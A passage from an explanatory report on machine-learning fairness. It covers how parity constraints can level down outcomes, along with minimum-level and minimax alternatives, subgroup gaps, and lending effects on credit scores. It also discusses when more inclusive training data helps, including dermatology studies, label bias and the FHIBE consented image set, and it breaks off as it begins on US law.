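| Result | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B |
|---|---|---|
| Levelling up | 80% | 80% |
| Levelling down | 60% | 60% |

With levelling down, the model misses 20 more of every 100 cancers in group A, and nobody in group B benefits. A fairness measure based only on the gap between the groups gives both results the same perfect score.

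In many real cases, one group gains and the other loses. If both groups end up at 70%, the verdict depends on whether A's loss was necessary for B's gain. It may have been necessary if the hospital can scan only a fixed number of people. Otherwise, the model could have helped B without harming A.

### Why common methods lower the better-off group

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that common fairness methods often level down, and that the people using these methods seldom notice. A parity criterion limits only the difference between two rates. Developers then pick the most accurate model that satisfies it, which usually means changing the least certain decisions in both groups.

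For example, an employer with no limit on places has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and wants to close a 20-point gap in selection rates that favors A. Among B's rejected applicants, the best ten each have a 45% chance of being qualified, and the next ten each have a 35% chance. Accepting all twenty adds four expected errors. The employer could instead accept only the best ten and reject ten people from A who each have a 55% chance. That adds two expected errors, but ten people in A lose their places, and B gains ten places instead of twenty.

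To test whether this happens with real tools, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example on census income data, using larger decision trees than the original. Under each of three constraints, the lower group's rate rose and the higher group's fell. They concede that this pattern alone does not show whether the losses were avoidable.

In work by Zietlow and colleagues on image classifiers, most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group. None of those methods used held-out data to determine error rates, although image classifiers can fit their training data perfectly. The decline may therefore be due more to poor model selection than to the constraint itself.

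Similar problems can arise in deployed systems. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta runs under a legal settlement to reduce differences in which groups see certain ads. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measures, but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement's measures do not prevent total views from falling.

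### When the best possible model levels down

Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, separate the effect of a constraint from the faults of particular methods by studying the rule that a developer with complete knowledge of the population would choose. This rule minimises a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives while keeping the gap between two groups within a limit. The gap may be in selection rates, true positive rates or false positive rates, and the disadvantaged group is the one with the lower rate before the constraint applies.

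If the decision rule can use group membership, the constraint raises the cut-off for the advantaged group and lowers it for the disadvantaged one. It therefore never reduces the disadvantaged group's selection rate or increases the advantaged group's. Tightening the constraint can only enlarge these shifts.

Without group membership, the rule has to work through the other features. It accepts an applicant with features x if

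η(x) > c + λν(x).

Here η(x) is the chance that an applicant with features x is qualified, c is the ordinary cut-off, and λ is the strength of the correction. ν(x) measures how much more typical those features are of one group than of the other. Applicants whose features are more typical of the advantaged group face a higher cut-off, even if they belong to the disadvantaged one. Yang and colleagues call people whose features suggest the wrong group "masked" candidates.

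Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 20 of 100 in group B hold a diploma. Diploma holders have a 52% chance of being qualified, and everyone else has a 10% chance. The employer at first accepts anyone whose chance exceeds 50%. A constraint then limits the gap in selection rates between the groups to 10 percentage points.

| Most accurate rule | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Gap (points) |
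|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Constraint, using group membership | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Constraint, without group membership | 15 | 5 | 10 |

Rejecting diploma holders reduces accuracy only slightly because those decisions are borderline, whereas accepting people without diplomas reduces it much more. Both constrained rules therefore close the gap entirely through rejections. The rule that can use group membership rejects 30 people from A and leaves B unchanged. The rule that can't use it must treat all diploma holders alike and accepts a random quarter of them. B then loses three quarters of its places, and the impact ratio stays at 0.33.

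The result would reverse if diploma holders had a 90% chance and everyone else 48%. The correction with the smallest loss would then be to accept three quarters of the people without diplomas, which would raise selection rates to 90% in A and 80% in B.

Yang and colleagues give conditions that guarantee each outcome. As λ grows, the rule rejects some applicants who look advantaged and accepts some who look disadvantaged. Neither group's rate can rise if all the possible rejections come before any of the acceptances, and neither can fall if all the acceptances come first. These conditions are demanding, because the first can hold only if the ordinary rule accepts nobody who looks disadvantaged, and the second only if it accepts everybody who looks advantaged. In less extreme cases, the rule may reject some people and accept others at the same time, and the net effect on each group depends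 on the data.

The pattern is the same for all three measures, so none is safer than the others in this respect. The analysis proves that a constraint can harm the group it is meant to protect, but not that it often does. It also leaves out equalised odds, which can require random changes that make decisions about one group worse.

### Minimum levels

A hospital could require the model to find at least 75% of cancers in every group, instead of requiring equal true positive rates. Making predictions worse for group A would not help the model meet this minimum for group B, so there is no reason to level down.

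Mittelstadt and colleagues compared floors with demographic parity on the census data. Parity raised women's rate of positive decisions and lowered men's. A floor set at women's rate under parity gave women the same rate without lowering men's, and it preserved more accuracy. Raising women's rate to men's original level reduced accuracy further.

It was avoidable because there was no limit on how many positive decisions the model could make. When resources are limited, a floor may require more of them. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) gives an example from environmental policy, where equalising benefits between richer and poorer areas reduced the benefit to the richer ones. Guaranteeing the richer areas what they would have received under a policy that only maximised total benefit required a budget at least 50% larger.

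Setting a minimum for each group can also leave a large gap between groups, and somebody has to decide how high the minimum should be. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes combining equality with a minimum for each group, so that a developer can try to narrow the gap but cannot push any group below the minimum.

### Minimax training

Minimax training looks for the model whose worst group error is as low as possible. If ε_k(h) is the error rate of model h in group k, the aim is to

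minimise over h the largest ε_k(h).

Suppose A makes up 80% of the population, and a developer can choose from three models:

| Model | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error | Which approach chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 6% | 25% | 9.8% | Ordinary training |
| Model 2 | 10% | 18% | 11.6% | Minimax |
| Model 3 | 22% | 22% | 22% | Equal error rates |

Only Model 3 has equal error rates, yet both groups have lower error rates under Model 2. In general, no group has a higher error rate under a minimax model than under an equal-error model of the same type. A minimax model makes the highest group error rate as low as possible, so that rate can't exceed the rate all groups share under the equal-error model.

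Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, find such models with a procedure much like the reductions method:

1. The program gives each group a weight equal to its share of the data.
2. It trains a model to minimise the weighted sum of the groups' errors.
3. It increases each group's weight according to that group's error, so the groups with the most errors gain influence.
4. It repeats the last two steps and returns a random mixture of all the models.

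The proof requires about 6,900 rounds to come within one percentage point of the best possible result for four groups. It also assumes that each round finds the best model for the current weights, which a program usually cannot guarantee when it minimises classification errors.

Diana and colleagues compared minimax training with an equal-error method on the COMPAS data, with groups defined by race and by sex. The minimax model's group error rates ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5%. Equalising the rates raised them all to between 38% and 39%, so even the group with the highest error rate under minimax training was worse off. On Seoul bicycle-hire data, where the groups were seasons, equalising errors raised them for autumn and winter and did not lower them for any season. Both results were measured on the training data, so they do not show how the models would perform on new cases.

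Minimax training can still add many errors in the better-off group. Per 1,000 people, moving from Model 1 to Model 2 adds 32 errors in A and removes 14 in B. If B is harder to predict, the method will raise A's error by a large amount to reduce B's slightly. Diana and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which minimises overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen maximum.

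Limiting false positives also requires setting a maximum rate rather than minimizing it, because a model can reduce false positives to zero by never predicting the outcome. On COMPAS, capping every group's false positive rate at 5% gave an overall error of 39%, compared with 44% when the model made no false positives.

*OxonFair* (2024), a paper on a fairness toolkit, notes that minimax training gives the same results as ordinary training if the ordinary model already has the lowest attainable worst-group error.

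*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares equality with concern for the worst-off in a theoretical model where a decision-maker sets a separate cut-off for each group. Giving more weight to the worst-off group's losses never lowers any group's acceptance rate, but giving more weight to the gap between groups can lower the advantaged group's rate.

### The case for equality when nobody gains

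Strict egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, so removing it makes the world better in one respect even if no one benefits. Their critics reply that an outcome cannot be better if it is better for nobody. Most egalitarians value welfare as well as equality, so they can say that levelling down in cancer screening increases equality but makes the overall result much worse.

A more practical defence is that unequal treatment can insult people or entrench their lower status. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the validity of the state's marriage law was settled. Opposite-sex couples could no longer get licences and same-sex couples still could not, but many gay and lesbian residents saw the decision as support for their cause. The motive matters, however. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate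 its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. The closure denied access to Black and white residents equally, but it expressed contempt for Black residents.

Equality has a further value when people compete. If A's unqualified applicants have an unearned advantage in a contest for jobs, removing it improves everyone else's prospects. This argument doesn't apply to cancer screening, because finding a tumour in one patient takes nothing from another. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes serve social change, but object that developers who apply a fairness constraint rarely identify such a purpose. Their objection is persuasive for medical models, but weaker for hiring models with a fixed number of places.

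### Gaps that race and sex hide

A constraint can also miss its target because it defines the groups too broadly. Suppose four equally large groups have these selection rates before and after a developer imposes demographic parity by race and by sex:

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| After | 35% | 65% | 65% | 35% |

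Before the change, the rate for men was 10 points higher than for women, and the rate for white applicants was 10 points higher than for Black applicants. Afterwards all four broad groups have a rate of 50%, but Black women are worse off than before. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example, a classifier that accepts every Black man and every white woman but nobody else.

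The problem also occurs with real data. Popoola and Sheppard report later experiments by Kearns's team in which common methods, including adversarial training and post-processing, often stayed within their fairness limits for single characteristics but left substantial gaps for combinations of them.

Kearns and colleagues proved that, when there are too many subgroups to check one by one, finding the worst-treated one is as hard as a learning problem that no known algorithm solves efficiently in every case. Ordinary learning algorithms often work on such problems in practice, so the researchers use one as an "auditor" during training. The auditor searches for the subgroup with the worst fairness violation, and the training program then penalises that violation and retrains the classifier.

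One experiment used records of 1,994 US communities to predict which had high rates of violent crime. Its method approximately equalised false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups defined by 18 characteristics, mostly about race, while keeping useful accuracy. These results come only from the training data. The method's definition of fairness also multiplies each subgroup's gap in false positive rates by its share of the population, so a limit of 0.01 still permits a 50-percentage-point gap for a subgroup that makes up 2% of people.

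### Loans that lower credit scores

A higher selection rate can harm the disadvantaged group if selection carries a risk. Yang and colleagues showed that when a rule uses group membership, the people it adds from the disadvantaged group are less likely to be qualified than those it already accepted, which in lending means more defaults.

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) modelled the consequences of fairness constraints in lending. The model assumes that a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. In one version, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. The table counts the profit on a repaid loan as 1.

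| Chance of repayment | Expected change in score | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | +41 | +0.25 |
| 75% | +19 | −0.25 |
| 60% | −15 | −1.00 |

A bank that maximises profit lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above 80%, but a loan raises a borrower's expected credit score whenever that chance is above 67%. A constraint that makes the bank lend more to a disadvantaged group therefore helps at first, because the extra loans go to people between 67% and 80%. If lending expands to people below 67%, their expected scores fall, which shrinks the group's gain and eventually leaves its average score lower than it was at the start.

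Liu and colleagues simulated lending under two fairness constraints, using the same credit scores as Hardt and colleagues. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but equal opportunity did not. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent more cautiously to everyone, and neither constraint lowered the average.

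Equal opportunity is not always safer than demographic parity. Liu and colleagues proved that either constraint can raise or lower the disadvantaged group's average score, depending on how scores are distributed. They also proved that under equal opportunity, a bank can make fewer loans to the group than it would with no constraint. Demographic parity is riskiest when the disadvantaged group is small, because the bank then sets the common lending rate mainly to suit the majority.

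The changes in score are assumed, and the model covers only one round of lending. It also assumes that a refusal does not harm the applicant, which understates the benefit of lending more. If the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay, it already lends too little, so a constraint can help more.

Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which the bank maximises the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting its loss of profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) develops a related method that trains a classifier under limits on its later effects. Both approaches depend on knowing how decisions change people's lives, so a lender must follow its borrowers after making the loan.

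## When does more inclusive training data help?

New training data can supply information that the existing data lacks, so it may lower one group's error rate without raising anyone else's. Constraints and cut-offs can move errors from one group to another, but they can't add that information. Whether new data helps depends on what causes the errors.

### Errors that shrink and errors that stay

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error rate into three parts. Variance is error from training on one limited sample, since another sample would have produced a somewhat different model. Bias, in the statistical sense, is error that arises when a type of model cannot fit a group's pattern. Noise is error that no model could avoid with the available features, because people with identical records have different outcomes.

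More examples of the same kind mainly reduce the variance. Chen and colleagues found that a group's error rate falls roughly along the curve

error = δ + α/n^β,

where n is the number of training examples from the group, and α and β describe how fast the error falls. The floor δ consists of the noise and any bias that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose that α is 2 and β is ½, so the error is the floor plus 2/√n.

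| Examples from the group | Error with a floor of 10% | Error with a floor of 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18.9% | 24.9% |
| 2,000 | 14.5% | 20.5% |
| 10,000 | 12.0% | 18.0% |
| Unlimited | 10.0% | 16.0% |

Suppose group A has 10,000 training examples, group B has 500, and no amount of data can bring either group's error below 10%. A's error is 12%, and B's is 6.9 percentage points higher. More data from B can close this gap, but the first 1,500 extra examples cut B's error by about 4.5 points, and the next 8,000 cut it by only about 2.5. If B's minimum error is instead 16% because a medical sensor reads less accurately on dark skin, more data from that sensor cannot bring B's error down to A's 12%. Closing the gap would then require a better sensor or an additional test.

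A developer can estimate how much new data would help before paying for it, by training on random subsets of increasing size and extending the trend. Chen and colleagues did this with 32,561 census records on income. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples cut the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. Their model trained on most of the records still had gaps of 6 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. The trends predicted gaps of about 4 and 8 points with unlimited data, so more data of the same kind would not have narrowed the false positive gap. Such forecasts are rough, because the gap that would remain with unlimited data is hard to estimate from a finite sample.

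To find out what else might help, Chen and colleagues looked for groups in which the model's error rates differed between women and men. Among executives and managers, it failed to identify 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In all other occupations the figures were much closer, at 54% and 46%. They suggest that more detailed job categories for managers could help, which would mean collecting a new feature instead of adding more people to the data.

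A group's share of the data is also a poor guide to its error rate. One model predicted deaths from the notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients. Its error rate was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the data, compared with 71% for White patients.

### Adding images of darker skin

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) directly tested the effect of new data on dermatology models in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. They collected 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, including 208 on light skin and 207 on dark skin. A biopsy had established whether each lesion was malignant. They tested existing models on the images, then fine-tuned two of them (continued their training) on 60% of the images. They used 20% to choose the best version and 20% for the final test, and repeated the process with 20 random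 splits.

The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random malignant lesion higher than a random benign one. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

About 390 images were enough to close the gap, and performance on light skin improved too. Daneshjou and colleagues also retrained DeepDerm on its original images with three methods meant to even out performance across groups. One of them minimised the worst group's loss, much like minimax training. The AUC on dark skin stayed between 0.45 and 0.50. This suggests that the old images lacked the necessary information, although the methods grouped images by source rather than skin tone, so they never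 targeted the gap directly.

The models may have learned about more than skin tone. The new training images came from the same clinics as the test images, and HAM10000 had previously been trained only on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a special magnifier. The diseases also differed by skin tone, with common types making up 42 of the 49 malignant lesions on light skin and 16 of the 48 on dark skin. When the researchers left out uncommon diseases, the gap before fine-tuning was 0.09 for DeepDerm and 0.13 for HAM10000, so uncommon diseases explain only part of it.

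### Which examples are missing?

Researchers have since tried to separate the effects of skin tone and disease. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review that pooled earlier results, put the average AUC for darker skin 0.07 below that for lighter skin. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect from unfamiliar diseases. They fitted a simple classifier to the internal features of a model trained on skin cancer. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which counts every category equally, was 62% on familiar lesions and 21% on images that mostly showed other conditions, such as eczema and infections. Guessing among the seven categories would give 14%.

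The gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was 10 to 18 points across the four models tested. Its direction varied, with the cancer model doing worst on the lightest skin and a general-purpose image model doing worst on the darkest. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and the two comparisons used different tasks, so the exact ranking of the causes is uncertain.

Kunwor and colleagues also found that a few new examples can help a lot if the model already represents the relevant differences. With ten labelled images per category, a model pre-trained on a wide range of skin conditions reached 41%, compared with 19% for the cancer model.

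*Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* found no link between a model's errors and patients' demographics in two clinical settings, but a clear link with certain types of skin condition. Selecting test images to match the mix of diseases in the model's original data raised accuracy from 71% to 79% in the setting where the model had performed worse. After retraining with extra examples of rarer conditions, the model performed comparably in both settings without this selection.

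Evidence that a fine-tuned model is fair can also be weaker than it looks. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) describes fine-tuned versions of SkinGPT-4, a model that discusses images of skin disease and was trained mostly on images of lighter skin. The best version had a demographic parity score of 0.83 for the lightest skin type and 0.90 for the darkest, but demographic parity doesn't measure whether the diagnoses are right.

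### Changing the balance without new people

When new data is too expensive, developers often rebalance what they have. Reweighing gives each training example the weight

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label),

so that group and label become statistically independent. In the hiring example, 700 of the 2,000 applicants are qualified, so each group would have 350 if qualification were independent of group.

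| Applicants | Actual number | Number if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 500 | 350 | 0.70 |
| A, unqualified | 500 | 650 | 1.30 |
| B, qualified | 200 | 350 | 1.75 |
| B, unqualified | 800 | 650 | 0.81 |

After weighting, 35% of each group counts as qualified. This pushes an ordinary learning algorithm towards equal selection rates but doesn't guarantee them, because the algorithm still uses the same features. If the records are accurate, weighting also makes the groups' base rates in the training data inaccurate.

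The weights add no information about B's qualified applicants. There are still only 200, and the model depends more heavily on each one. B's 1,000 applicants now provide about as much information as 877 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σw)²/Σw².

Resampling changes the balance by copying or deleting examples. Suppose the groups with 10,000 and 500 examples (A and B) each have an error floor of 10%, and each group's error depends only on its own examples. Deleting 9,500 of A's examples makes the groups equal in size and closes the gap in error, but only by raising A's error from 12% to 18.9%. B's error stays the same, so this is levelling down. Repeating B's examples so that each appears twenty times leaves A's error unchanged, but B still has only 500 distinct people, and a flexible model may memorise them.

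Rebalancing is more useful when groups have different patterns and a single model cannot fit them all well. Giving group B more weight moves the model closer to B's pattern, which can reduce the statistical bias in its predictions for B, although their variance remains.

Developers can also add synthetic examples to training data. Kabir (2026), in *SCGAN-generated skin-tone-balanced extension of the HAM10000 dataset for fairer dermatological AI*, generated 10,000 images of skin lesions, half on medium and half on dark skin. These images add no data from new patients, so their value depends on how well the generator depicts disease on skin tones that may have been rare in its own training data. The review *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes evidence that synthetic skin images can be unreliable for diagnosis.

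### When a group's share makes no difference

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, studied rebalancing while holding the total number of examples constant. They trained models on chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments, then retrained the last layer on versions of each data set in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

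The results varied greatly. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether its retraining data contained only older patients or none. A skin model was almost 10 percentage points less accurate on images from one source if it had been trained on none from that source. Groups often gained nothing from a larger share of the data, even when they had been scarce in the original data or the original model had performed poorly on them. These usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit.

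The difference in how the model represented the groups predicted the benefit of more inclusive training data. Alloula and colleagues illustrate this with a model that decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Half the digits are red and half are green. A model retrained only on red digits can still classify green ones, because colour doesn't affect whether a digit is odd or even. But a model retrained only on low digits does badly on high ones, because it needs to recognise each digit's shape.

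They also proved a limit on the effect when only the model's last layer changes. Changing the mix of groups in the training data can then change one group's balanced accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall balanced accuracy. Here, ε is the largest difference between groups, among people with the same true label, in the probability that the model's representation of a person falls in any given region. If ε is 0.02 and overall balanced accuracy stays the same, no group's balanced accuracy can change by more than 4 percentage points. For ordinary accuracy, the bound also requires the groups to have equal base rates.

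In a further test on two large X-ray models, balancing the data by gender or race made little difference. Balancing it by the type of procedure or the angle of the X-ray raised average accuracy across the groups by 2 to 3 points. A hospital with a limited budget could measure the separation first and spend its money on the groups where it is large. These experiments covered only simple yes-or-no tasks and broad groups such as white and non-white. They also reallocated a fixed number of examples, so they don't show whether adding people to a small data set would help.

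### Damaging the data on purpose

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, compared the three faults in one experiment. They used seven public data sets on income, reoffending, neighbourhood crime, employment, credit and medical images, and damaged the training data in controlled ways:

- For under-representation, they deleted 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group.
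- For label bias, they changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative.
- For proxies, they removed features one at a time, starting with the one most closely related to group membership, and repeated the test of label bias after each removal.

They trained each model ten times and tested it on undamaged data. The table shows the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change from the gap when the training data was undamaged. Proxy strength is the AUC of a classifier that predicts people's group from the other features, so 0.5 means no information and 1 means perfect identification.

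| Data and characteristic | Undamaged | Group absent | 20% of positives relabelled | All positives relabelled | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 8 | 21* | 21* | 55* | 0.93 |
| Income, marital status | 36 | 29* | 43* | 63* | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Neighbourhood crime, race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67* | 0.98 |
| Employment, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
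| German credit, age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25* | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 6* | 9* | 48* | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 9 | 11 | 16* | 28* | 0.89 |

Deleting 80% of the disadvantaged group changed the gap by 3 points at most. Even deleting the whole group widened it significantly in only two of the eight cases, and narrowed it in one. Label bias did much more damage. Relabelling a fifth of the positive examples widened the gap significantly in four cases, and relabelling all of them did so in six.

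Label bias did the most damage where proxies were strong. In the four cases with a proxy strength above 0.9, complete label bias produced gaps of 48 to 67 points. The change was not significant in COMPAS and the employment data, which had the weakest proxies. When Ceccon and colleagues removed proxies, the same amount of label bias had less effect on the gap.

To see why the faults interact, suppose that in each group 60% of applicants with a certain diploma are suitable, but assessors overlooked half of the suitable ones in B, so only 30% of B's diploma holders are recorded as suitable. The model accepts anyone whose chance of being suitable, based on these records, is above 50%.

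| B's share of the training data | Strong proxies | No proxies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Accepts both groups | Accepts both groups |
| 10% | Accepts only A | Accepts both groups (average 57%) |
| 50% | Accepts only A | Rejects both groups (average 45%) |

If strong proxies let the model tell the groups apart, it learns the assessors' error about group B. Otherwise, it has to treat everyone alike, and the error either averages out or harms both groups. In the COMPAS, employment and credit data, the advantaged group's true positive rate fell as the researchers relabelled more of the other group, so a small gap between the groups in these data partly reflects worse results for everyone.

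The example also shows how adding people with biased labels can hurt them. With 20% of positive cases relabelled, the gap was smaller in six of the eight comparisons when the disadvantaged group was left out of training. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that omission can be preferable, but their figures support this only weakly, because most of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. The clearest difference was for marital status, where omission narrowed the gap by 13 points.

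The experiment is good evidence that under-representation often matters less than people assume, but it doesn't show that under-representation is harmless. A model can do without examples of a group if what it learns from other people also applies to that group, as it did with the red and green digits. The test data were also "unbiased" only because the researchers had not altered them. If the original labels were wrong, the test repeated the error. Daneshjou and colleagues describe the labels of the skin-condition data as unreliable because no biopsy confirmed the cancers. Their own images added both darker skin and better labels, which may be why they made a much larger difference.

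Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing before using it for training.

### When spending stands in for need

Ceccon and colleagues knew which labels were wrong because they had changed them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a case of label bias in real use. US health systems used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care. The program was supposed to find the people with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost.

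The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. An audit of the program's cost predictions would not have revealed this, because they were about equally accurate for both groups.

The researchers then trained new models on the same patients and features, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of those in the top 3% of scores when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Adding more records of Black patients would not have had this effect if cost had remained the label.

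The new label can also mislead, because a chronic condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Patients with little access to care may therefore still seem healthier than they are. Ceccon and colleagues recommend comparing several possible labels, with advice from experts in the field. They also suggest treating it as a warning sign when a model separates positive from negative cases less well in one group than in another. This gap grew with label bias in nearly all of their data sets, but a real difference between the groups can also produce it.

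### Why balanced image sets can still fail

Equal numbers of images do not produce equal error rates if one group is harder to learn about. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* compared a skin-cancer model trained on images of lighter skin with one trained on the same number of images of darker skin. The model for darker skin did worse. A suggested reason is that skin diseases vary more in appearance on darker skin and stand out less from the surrounding skin. If so, training would require more images of darker skin than of lighter skin. The sample was small, so this remains a hypothesis.

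*The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) also found unequal performance after training on balanced data. Training a separate model for each of three skin-type groups raised AUC in all three. But in Chen and colleagues' preliminary tests, separate models raised both groups' error rates because each model had fewer examples to learn from. Separate models are the better choice when the groups' patterns differ enough to outweigh the lost data.

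Broad groups can also hide an imbalance. A data set can have equal numbers of images of light, medium and dark skin but very few of the darkest skin. When *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) sorted one model's results into six skin-tone groups instead of three, the largest gap in true positive rates between groups rose from 26 to 35 percentage points. Splitting broad groups almost always widens the gap somewhat, because a broad group's rate is an average of the rates of the narrower groups within it.

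The Gender Shades audit made face analysis the best-known case of unequal performance. The variety missing from the training data there may have little to do with the number of people in each group. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) tested many models on FHIBE, a set of photographs with detailed labels. Three models that check whether two pictures show the same person were less accurate for people who use the pronouns she/her. The paper linked this to greater variety in hairstyles, so a developer could make the model less sensitive to hairstyle instead of collecting more pictures of women. Models that identify the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair. These are statistical associations, so a developer would have to retrain the model to confirm the cause.

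### Larger sets and stereotypes

Copying images from the web is the cheapest way to get more of them, but they come with the web's captions and associations. If men appear in 80% of the pictures in a search for "doctor", ten times as many pictures from the same search will still show men about 80% of the time. *Large image datasets* (2020) criticised ImageNet and similar collections for how they labelled people and for using their pictures without consent.

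Xiang and colleagues found such associations in CLIP (2021) and BLIP-2 (2023), two widely used models trained on web images. When asked to choose a description of a person's gender, CLIP left the gender unspecified for 69% of people who use he/him and 38% of those who use she/her. It also linked people of African or Asian ancestry with rural scenes. BLIP-2 sometimes answered a neutral question about a person's occupation with "drug dealer" or "prostitute", and its answers varied with pronouns and ancestry. The researchers did not compare models trained on smaller datasets, so these tests don't show how much the size of the training data contributed to the stereotypes.

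### Consent, payment and exposure

Scraping also takes pictures from people who never agreed to it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes a collection of celebrity faces that its creators withdrew after finding that it included people who merely had an online presence. A Creative Commons licence does not solve the problem, because it covers copyright and the person in a photograph may not be the one who licensed it. Of the 27 image sets that Xiang and colleagues compared with their own, only four mentioned consent, and their creators had withdrawn seven.

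FHIBE, which Sony AI published in *Nature* in 2025, shows how images of people can be collected with consent. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. Each person signed a consent form that explained the use of biometric data, and they reported their own ancestry and pronouns so that annotators didn't have to guess. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. Participants can withdraw their images at any time and keep the payment, and Sony AI has promised to replace withdrawn images where possible. The team also painted over bystanders and number plates, and left individual answers about disability and pregnancy out of the published data.

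Collecting data this way is expensive. The team paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, and rejected almost two thirds of them. Checking, legal work and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total is roughly $74 per published image, excluding the salaries of 25 staff who worked on the project at various times over two to three years. At $10.75 an image, a collection as large as ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images, would cost about $13 million even if every image passed the checks.

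Data suppliers generally pay more for participants from groups that are hard to recruit, which gives others a reason to misstate their background. The FHIBE team removed suspicious submissions but could not always verify that the sender was the person in the picture. The images are also less varied than scraped ones, with most people near the camera and in the centre of the frame. Many models did better on them than on scraped test sets, so a good result on FHIBE may overstate how well a model works elsewhere.

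To fill a quota for a small group, collectors have to approach the same few people repeatedly, which makes those people easier to identify and to track with face recognition. Xiang and colleagues call this "hypervisibility" and cite it as a reason to look for other causes of a gap before collecting more faces. Their own collection effort was large, but when they divided people by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together, the resulting 1,234 groups had a median of nine images each, too few to measure error rates reliably.

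FHIBE is an image dataset for testing models. Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?* prohibits its use as training data, with a narrow exception for tools that reduce bias. A developer can use it to discover that a face model fails on grey beards, but has to find more pictures of them elsewhere for training. Xiang and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to collect images to FHIBE's standard at the scale training requires.

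## Which of these corrections does the law require, allow or forbid?

In the United States, the legality of a correction depends largely on when it uses people's race, sex or other protected characteristics. Some corrections use these characteristics only to test a model, while others also use them to train it. The hardest corrections to defend are those in which an employer considers each applicant's characteristics when making the decision.

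| Use of group membership | Remedies | Position in US employment law |
|---|---|---|
| In testing only | Bias audits, choosing among finished models, finding and replacing a biased label | Generally lawful |
| In training | Fairness constraints, adversarial training, reweighing | Disputed |
| At the decision | Separate cut-offs, random changes to one group's results, bonus points | Unlawful in employment tests for race, colour, religion, sex and national origin |

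### Pressure from both sides

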